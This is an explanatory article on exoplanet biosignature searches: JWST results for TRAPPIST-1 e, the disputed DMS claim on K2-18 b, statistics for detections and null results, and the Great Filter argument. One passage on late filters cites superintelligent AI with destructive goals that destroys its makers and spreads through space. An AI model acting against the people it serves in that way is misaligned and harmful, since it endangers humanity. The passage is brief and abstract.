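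JWST observed four transits of the planet between June and October 2023. Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, concluded that contamination from the star dominated the spectra, which differed significantly between visits. In a companion paper of the same title, Glidden and colleagues (2025) found that a flat line fits the combined data adequately. A bare rock, thick cloud or an atmosphere of heavy gases could each produce a flat line. The lack of a carbon dioxide signal counts against a Venus-like atmosphere and a clear Mars-like one. The data slightly favour methane in a nitrogen atmosphere, but the preference is not statistically significant.

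A follow-up programme uses the innermost planet, TRAPPIST-1 b, to remove the star's contamination from the spectrum of TRAPPIST-1 e. Planet b probably has no atmosphere, so any features in its spectrum should come from the star. If the two planets transit within eight hours of each other, the star rotates little between transits, and dividing e's spectrum by b's should cancel the star's effect. *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (Allen, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to observe 15 such pairs in about 130 hours. In simulations, 15 pairs always gave strong evidence of an Earth-like atmosphere if one was there.

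The same simulations suggest that FS may be low. The simulated planet had the gases of today's Earth, including oxygen and ozone, but the analysis reliably identified only carbon dioxide. It sometimes found methane and never confidently detected the rest. Even if one of JWST's best targets had Earth's air, 130 hours of observation might not identify a gas that points to life.

The correction has been harder to apply to real observations than to simulations. In some of the first three pairs of transits, flares changed the star between the two transits, which undermines the correction. *Leveraging Impact Parameter to Mitigate the Transit Light Source Effect* (2026) adds that the two planets cross different latitudes of the star, where spots may be more or less common. However, an earlier test on planets b and c, whose transits partly overlapped, reduced the star's noise at short wavelengths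 by a factor of 2.5.

The interference from starspots may also vary. *Atmospheric Reconnaissance of TRAPPIST-1 f with JWST NIRISS SOSS* (2026) reports no evidence of it in five transits of TRAPPIST-1 f, the next planet out from TRAPPIST-1 e, although a flare apparently distorted one of the spectra. *Veiled in Starlight* (2026) simulated TRAPPIST-1 f with severe contamination and found that a short observing programme could reveal a carbon dioxide atmosphere, but that detecting other gases would take more time than earlier studies had predicted. In August 2026, the programme on TRAPPIST-1 e was still under way, and astronomers had not confirmed an atmosphere there.

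Lunine and Bahcall (2025), in *Characterization of exoplanets in the James Webb Space Telescope era*, counted ten rocky planets with published JWST transmission spectra, none with a definite atmosphere. The first reported detection of an atmosphere on a rocky planet in the habitable zone came from a ground-based telescope, which found helium at LHS 1140 b, as Anderson (2026) reported in *1st atmosphere detected on Earth-like, habitable-zone world*. Helium is not a sign of life, but the result suggests that at least some of these planets keep an atmosphere.

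### The dispute over K2-18 b

The best-known claim of a biosignature gas concerns K2-18 b, which the Seager equation does not count because it is not a rocky planet. K2-18 b is a sub-Neptune, 2.6 times as wide as Earth, with a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. It receives about as much starlight as Earth does. Some astronomers think it could have a water ocean under the hydrogen, while others favour a deep atmosphere or molten rock.

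In 2023 Nikku Madhusudhan's team at Cambridge reported methane and carbon dioxide from JWST's near-infrared data, with a hint of DMS. Astronomers using the Hubble telescope had earlier mistaken the methane feature for water. The evidence for DMS was 2.4σ, a level that noise alone produces about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 370 for 3σ. That evidence also depended on how the team aligned data from different detectors.

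Seager and colleagues judged that claim by three criteria:

- Detection: the signal must be robust.
- Attribution: it must come from the proposed gas and not from another.
- Interpretation: what astronomers infer about the planet must be reliable, and for a sign of life they must rule out lifeless sources.

They concluded that the 2023 claim failed all three because the signal was weak, other sulfur gases absorb at similar wavelengths, and DMS might form without life.

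Madhusudhan's team then observed one transit at longer wavelengths with JWST's mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, where DMS has several strong features. In 2025 they reported evidence at about 3σ for DMS, the related gas dimethyl disulfide, or both. The data were about 20 times more probable under a model with these gases than one without them.

New near-infrared data did not strengthen the case. *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) added four transits and found only marginal signs of DMS. The evidence did not exceed 3σ in any version of the analysis, and it fell below about 2σ unless the model included a strong haze. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) reviewed the reanalyses, some of which found no statistical evidence for either sulfur gas. Another study tested 650 molecules and found moderate support for many of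 them.

Madhusudhan's team replied in September 2026 with *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026), which applied one method to ten planets and more than 150 molecules. They reasoned that an instrumental fault should produce similar features in every planet's spectrum, and that random noise should not produce matching features in the spectra of different planets. The spectra of K2-18 b and two other cool sub-Neptunes resembled one another and were consistent with complex molecules. The spectra of the other seven planets, which are hotter or larger, could be explained with only simple molecules, if any.

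This is a reasonable argument that the features are real, though it rests on one MIRI transit per planet. It is much weaker as evidence for DMS. In the team's two original versions of the K2-18 b spectrum, ten molecules passed the threshold, and chloroethane fitted better than DMS. DMS was one of three molecules that passed in both of those versions and in three more from another group. Binet and colleagues conclude that more observations are needed to identify the molecules and to learn whether life or ordinary chemistry made them.

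Even a secure identification of DMS would not meet the last criterion. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that DMS is an ambiguous sign of life because researchers have proposed ways it could form without life. Observing more transits can reduce the noise and may distinguish DMS from similar molecules, but it cannot show which process made the gas.

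### Candidates and the missing term

Seager and colleagues expect JWST to find "biosignature gas candidates" but doubt it can ever prove that a gas comes from life. The Seager equation cannot predict how many candidates a search will report, because the term FS lowers N to account for planets with life that the telescope misses, but no term adds lifeless planets that appear to have life.

Let M be the number of planets the telescope examines, and q the chance that a planet without a detectable biosignature gas produces a false alarm. The expected number of candidates is then:

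candidates = M × FL × FS + M × (1 − FL × FS) × q

The first part is the equation's N, and the second is the number of false alarms. The table uses the 4.5 planets and the FS of 0.5 from the second-hand 2013 inputs, with an illustrative q of 5 per cent.

| FL | True detections expected | False alarms expected | Share of candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 51% |
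| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 9% |

False alarms hardly matter if FL, the fraction of planets with life, is 1, as Seager optimistically assumed. If only one planet in a hundred has life, false alarms outnumber real detections by about ten to one.

Nobody knows q, and 5 per cent could be too low. The more molecules a search covers, the more likely it is that noise will resemble one of them. If an analysis tested 150 molecules independently at 3σ, noise would produce at least one apparent detection about a third of the time. The real rate from noise is lower because many molecules have similar spectra, so the tests are not independent. However, starspots, mistaken identifications and lifeless sources of the gases all add further false positives.

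## What a detection or a null result would imply

Astronomers can also use the Seager equation in reverse, to estimate how common life is from the results of a finished search. One confirmed detection would set a minimum for FL, the fraction of planets with life. A search that finds nothing can set a maximum, but only if astronomers know how often they would miss life that is there.

### If the search finds nothing

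The terms for stars, planets and transits predict how many planets a telescope can examine. After a search, astronomers know that number, n, and no longer need those terms. Each planet has a chance FL × FS of showing a biosignature gas. If the planets are independent, the chance that none of them shows one is:

(1 − FL × FS)^n

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of FL × FS at which a search would come up empty only one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

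upper limit on FL × FS = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing by FS, the share of inhabited planets with a detectable gas, gives the limit on FL.

| Planets examined, all empty | Limit on FL × FS | Limit on FL if FS = 0.5 | Limit on FL if FS = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | none | none |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | none |
| 25 | 11% | 23% | none |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 58% |

"None" means that finding nothing would be unsurprising even if every planet had life. If FS is 0.1, a search must find no biosignature gases on 29 planets before it can set any limit on FL. JWST has only a few Earth-sized targets, so a null result from them would probably leave FL unconstrained.

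*The DRAKE mission* proposes a space telescope dedicated to measuring FL on the planets of M dwarfs. It calculates upper limits on FL of 24 per cent if 10 planets show no sign of life and 6 per cent if 50 show none. The 24 per cent is slightly below the table's 26 because the method in effect treats all values of FL as equally likely before the observations. The paper does not account for inhabited planets with no detectable biosignature gas, so its figures are limits on FL × FS rather than FL alone.

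A survey of 50 planets in ten years would need a mirror about 17 metres wide (JWST's is 6.5 metres) and an almost unrestricted view of the sky. A 10-metre telescope could examine about 20. The mission would also need about 60 known planets to choose from. According to the paper, the count in 2022 was 14 planets smaller than two Earth radii that transit M dwarfs and orbit in the optimistic habitable zone, and only nine were within 100 parsecs.

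With so few planets, the conclusion depends heavily on what people believed before the search (their prior). *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) tested five priors for how common a feature such as life is. Under one, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under the most pessimistic, either nearly all planets have the feature or nearly none do. After four planets without the feature, the average estimate of the fraction that have it is 17 per cent under the even prior and 0.1 per cent under the pessimistic one. The choice of prior stops mattering much somewhere between 20 and 50 planets.

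Angerhausen and colleagues also set a stricter standard of 99.9 per cent confidence. At that level, finding the feature on none of about 40 planets would show that fewer than a fifth have it, and finding it on none of about 80 would show that fewer than a tenth do. The Habitable Worlds Observatory might be able to test 17 planets for oxygen, and finding none would limit the share with detectable oxygen to at most 26 per cent.

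Missed life could weaken a null result more than a small sample would. Angerhausen and colleagues find that if a fifth of the empty results are wrong, the best estimate of the share of planets with life never falls below 20 per cent, however many planets the survey covers. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because it holds the share of wrong results fixed even if life is very rare. In the Seager equation, however, observers can miss life only on planets that have it, so for a given FS, finding nothing on more planets always lowers the limit on FL. But nobody knows FS. Angerhausen and colleagues therefore recommend a narrower question, such as what share of planets of a certain size and temperature have both methane and oxygen above set levels. A survey could answer that question reliably, but we would learn less about life in general.

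### If the search finds life

A confirmed detection would set a minimum for FL even if FS remained unknown, because FS cannot be more than 1 and FL is therefore at least as large as FL × FS. Suppose astronomers examine four planets and find a gas that certainly comes from life on one of them. The chance of at least one such find is 1 − (1 − FL × FS)^4, which is 5 per cent when FL × FS is 1.3 per cent and lower when FL × FS is smaller. FL would then be at least 1.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the four planets were typical of the ten billion potentially habitable planets that Balbi and Grimaldi assume for the Galaxy, at least 130 million planets would have life.

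Published guesses for the chance of life range over dozens of powers of ten. Finding no life on fifty planets would exclude only the values above 6 per cent, even with perfect instruments. A single detection would exclude almost all values below 1 per cent.

This reasoning assumes that life began separately on the other planet. If life can travel between stars, for example inside rocks, a single origin could explain life on both planets. This doubt would be stronger for life found on Mars, because rocks could have carried microbes between Mars and Earth.

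### The Great Filter argument

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that a large, old Galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations. Distance alone does not explain it. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, and many planets are billions of years older than Earth.

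The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, divided the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space into nine steps:

1. A suitable star system
2. A molecule that copies itself, such as RNA
3. Simple cells
4. Complex cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Our present stage
9. Colonisation on a vast scale

As far as we can see, nothing has completed all nine steps, so at least one must be very improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed it if it lies in the early steps, but will probably fail too if it lies between our present stage and colonisation.

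A simple calculation shows how FL enters the argument. Assume ten billion habitable planets, and let V be the chance that an inhabited planet produces a civilisation we would have noticed by now. Then:

expected number of visible civilisations = 10^10 × FL × V

We see none, so the expected number is probably not much above one, and FL × V must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. If FL is 10⁻¹⁰ or less, life is rare enough to explain why we see none, and V can have any value. If FL turns out to be 0.1, meaning life exists on one planet in ten, V must be below about 10⁻⁹.

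A detection would therefore show that something after the origin of life is extremely improbable, but not whether it comes before or after our stage. V is the chance that life reaches our stage multiplied by the chance that a civilisation at our stage becomes visible. A V of 10⁻⁹ could mean that one inhabited planet in a billion reaches our stage and all of those civilisations become visible, or that every inhabited planet reaches our stage and one civilisation in a billion becomes visible.

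Finding life elsewhere should still make people more worried about humanity's future. Suppose someone thinks the Great Filter, the step that stops most planets from producing a spacefaring civilization, is equally likely to lie at the origin of life, between that origin and our stage, or ahead of us. Learning that life is common would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter is ahead of us from a third to a half. This is why Bostrom writes that "no news is good news" and hopes that Mars is lifeless.

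A survey of exoplanets that found no biosignature gases would be only slightly good news. If FL were just under the 6 per cent limit set by finding none on 50 planets, the Galaxy could still have almost 600 million inhabited planets, and V would still have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

### Dangers that could form a late filter

Hanson names nuclear war, ecological collapse and physics experiments that destroy the world as possible late filters. Bostrom adds a genetically engineered superbug, weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, superintelligent AI with destructive goals, and a permanent totalitarian regime that uses new methods of surveillance and mind control.

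A danger can be serious for humanity without being a plausible Great Filter, because a filter has to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom thinks asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. He thinks a more likely filter is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. Superintelligent AI meets the first condition, but it doesn't explain well why we see no other civilisations, because an AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space itself and would then be as visible as they would have been.

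### Why oxygen would matter more than methane

Life on Earth made methane long before oxygen built up, so methane from life on another planet would show that the origin of life is not the main obstacle, but little about any later step. Oxygen from life would also show that organisms there had evolved oxygen-releasing photosynthesis.

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may be a hard step. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, note that it appears to have evolved only once, in the ancestors of cyanobacteria. Bostrom rules out photosynthesis as a filter because it evolved several times on Earth, but his argument applies to using light for energy in general.

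The atmospheres that future surveys find on Earth-like planets should depend on how hard it is for life to begin and for oxygen to build up. If the origin of life is the hard step, biosignature gases should be rare. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is the hard step, many planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's and few should have much oxygen. If none of these steps is hard, both kinds of atmosphere should be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets.

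JWST is unlikely to detect oxygen on a rocky planet, so this comparison will have to wait for later telescopes. Even if oxygen turned out to be common, several early filters would remain possible, including the evolution of complex cells. Bostrom points out that complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once.

### Other explanations of the silence

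Astronomers may not have searched enough. Lingam and Loeb estimate that an untargeted search has a one-in-a-million chance of intercepting a signal from a given broadcasting civilisation. With their optimistic inputs, and an inhabited planet around every star, about 10,000 civilisations would be broadcasting in the Galaxy now, but the expected number of detections would be only 0.01.

Brief signals are especially easy to miss. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) concludes that signs of technology lasting about 1,000 years are detectable only if they are extremely common, with at least one per nearby star system, or if something made civilisations appear at about the same time. A civilisation might be detectable for only 10,000 years, a millionth of its star's ten-billion-year lifetime. This could account for six of the nine powers of ten in the example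 above. After that period, the civilisation might still exist but no longer transmit.

These points explain a lack of signals much better than a lack of colonies. Bostrom argues that even if most civilisations chose to stay at home or hide, a single expansionist one could fill the Galaxy. Hanson adds that a policy of leaving nearly all visible stars untouched would need extraordinary coordination to enforce. He takes physical obstacles more seriously, and accepts that if fast interstellar travel is effectively impossible, there is less of a filter to explain.

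The silence is also unsurprising to anyone who already thinks life may be extremely rare. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which estimates of how often life begins span more than 200 powers of ten. That range includes rates low enough to act as an early filter, so the silence by itself is only weak evidence for a late one. A confirmed biosignature would weaken this reply by ruling out the very low values of FL it depends on.

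### Whether our own existence favours a late filter

Some people think our own existence is evidence of how common life is. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010), for example, starts from the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should favour possible worlds with more observers in their position.

Suppose a galaxy has a billion inhabited planets and V is 10⁻⁹. About one planet reaches our stage if the filter is early, and all billion do if it is late. The late-filter galaxy has a billion times as many civilisations like ours, so the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of a late filter over an early one by a billion. Someone who accepted this would already be almost certain of a late filter, so a biosignature would hardly change their mind. Hanson accepted the reasoning in his blog post *Very Bad News*.

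The principle is disputed. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some group. Grace later applied three such principles to the filter, and *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces her abstract. Two of them always raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of self-sampling depends on the inputs. She notes that at most one of the three is correct.

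*SIA won't doom you* objects that the result depends on how likely one initially considers each early-filter and late-filter world. Another objection is that the self-indication assumption favours the view that we are in a simulation, if an advanced civilisation could run simulations containing vast numbers of people with our experiences. The filter would then have to be late only in the simulated world, if at all. These disputes leave Grace's argument too uncertain to settle where the filter is.

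### Whether the evolutionary steps were improbable

Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in biological evolution. He draws on the "hard-steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, and Earth may stay habitable for only another billion or so. Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all.

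Hanson uses an analogy with locks to explain why hard evolutionary steps should be roughly evenly spaced on a planet that completes them all. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt to open all five fails. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks take similar average times, between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each, even though the hardest is a hundred times harder than the easiest of the three. The candidate hard steps on Earth are also roughly evenly spaced, but we can't infer from the spacing how hard each one was.

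Mills and colleagues instead suggest that humans arrived late because conditions on Earth were unsuitable for them earlier. They estimate that humans need more than half of today's oxygen level, and Earth has reliably had that much for only roughly the last 9 per cent of its history. On this view, each major step followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it.

They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once really did. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have kept others from doing so. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired their photosynthetic structures directly from cyanobacteria only once, until they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done so separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion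 years earlier, nobody would recognise them as a second case.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If their alternative is right, something else must explain why we have not detected other civilisations. Planets with the right origin or conditions may be rare, civilisations may rarely get far beyond our stage, or civilisations may be common and astronomers have not searched enough. Their model predicts the last of these, with detectable technology common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

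### Searching for technology

Whether to search for technology as well as biosignature gases depends on how many finds each search is likely to make. Lingam and Loeb estimated the ratio by dividing a version of the Drake equation by one almost identical to Seager's. Both contain the number of habitable planets per star and the fraction of them with life, so those terms cancel:

technology finds / biosignature finds = (NG / N*) × C × (L / T) × D / (FQ × FO × FS)

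The terms and values are:

- NG, the number of stars in the Galaxy (100 billion), and N*, the number in the biosignature search (30,000).
- C, the fraction of inhabited planets that develop a communicating civilisation (0.1).
- L, how long such a civilisation lasts (10,000 years), and T, the age of the Galaxy (10 billion years).
- D, the chance of intercepting a given civilisation's signal (one in a million).
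- FQ, FO and FS, at 0.2, 0.001 and 0.1.

The ratio is about 0.02, or one detection of technology for every 50 planets with a biosignature gas. Lingam and Loeb concluded that the search for technology deserved at least $10 million a year, given the roughly $500 million a year going to biosignatures. The ratio is this high only because radio and laser signals can cross the Galaxy. For signs of human-level technology, such as industrial pollution, on the planets JWST examines, it falls to about one in 100,000.

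Because FL cancels, the ratio is useful even though nobody knows how common life is. It cannot show whether either search will succeed, since both fail if life is rare enough. It also depends on guesses about C and L. If each of four hard steps after the origin of life had a one per cent chance, C would be 10⁻⁸, and the search for technology would be almost hopeless compared with the search for biosignature gases.

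A few very old civilisations could instead raise the ratio. If 1 per cent of civilisations last 100 million years and the rest last less than 10,000, the average lifetime is about a million years, and the ratio rises from 0.02 to 2. Lingam and Loeb also suppose that a civilisation might settle one new site every 10,000 years. If each site sends signals, the ratio reaches about 200.

Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues note in *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) that the Drake equation ties each civilisation to one inhabited planet, but technology can spread to lifeless worlds, copy itself and outlast its makers. In the Solar System, only Earth has an obvious biosignature, while Earth, Venus, Mars and Jupiter all had working technology on or around them in 2022. The spacecraft's signals are too weak for this to be a fair comparison of what distant astronomers could detect, but the example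 shows that technology does not need a living planet. Wright and colleagues estimate that, in extreme cases, spreading could multiply the number of sites with technology by ten billion.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) cautions against expecting long-lived technology to outnumber short-lived technology, because technology that needs energy and maintenance requires more of both the longer it runs. Long-lived technology could still make up most of what astronomers find, because a sign that lasts longer is more likely to be visible when someone looks.

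The more widely alien technology spreads, the harder it is to explain why nobody has seen any. Lingam and Loeb acknowledge this conflict with the Fermi paradox, but add that astronomers have not searched even the Sun's neighbourhood thoroughly enough to rule out alien probes.
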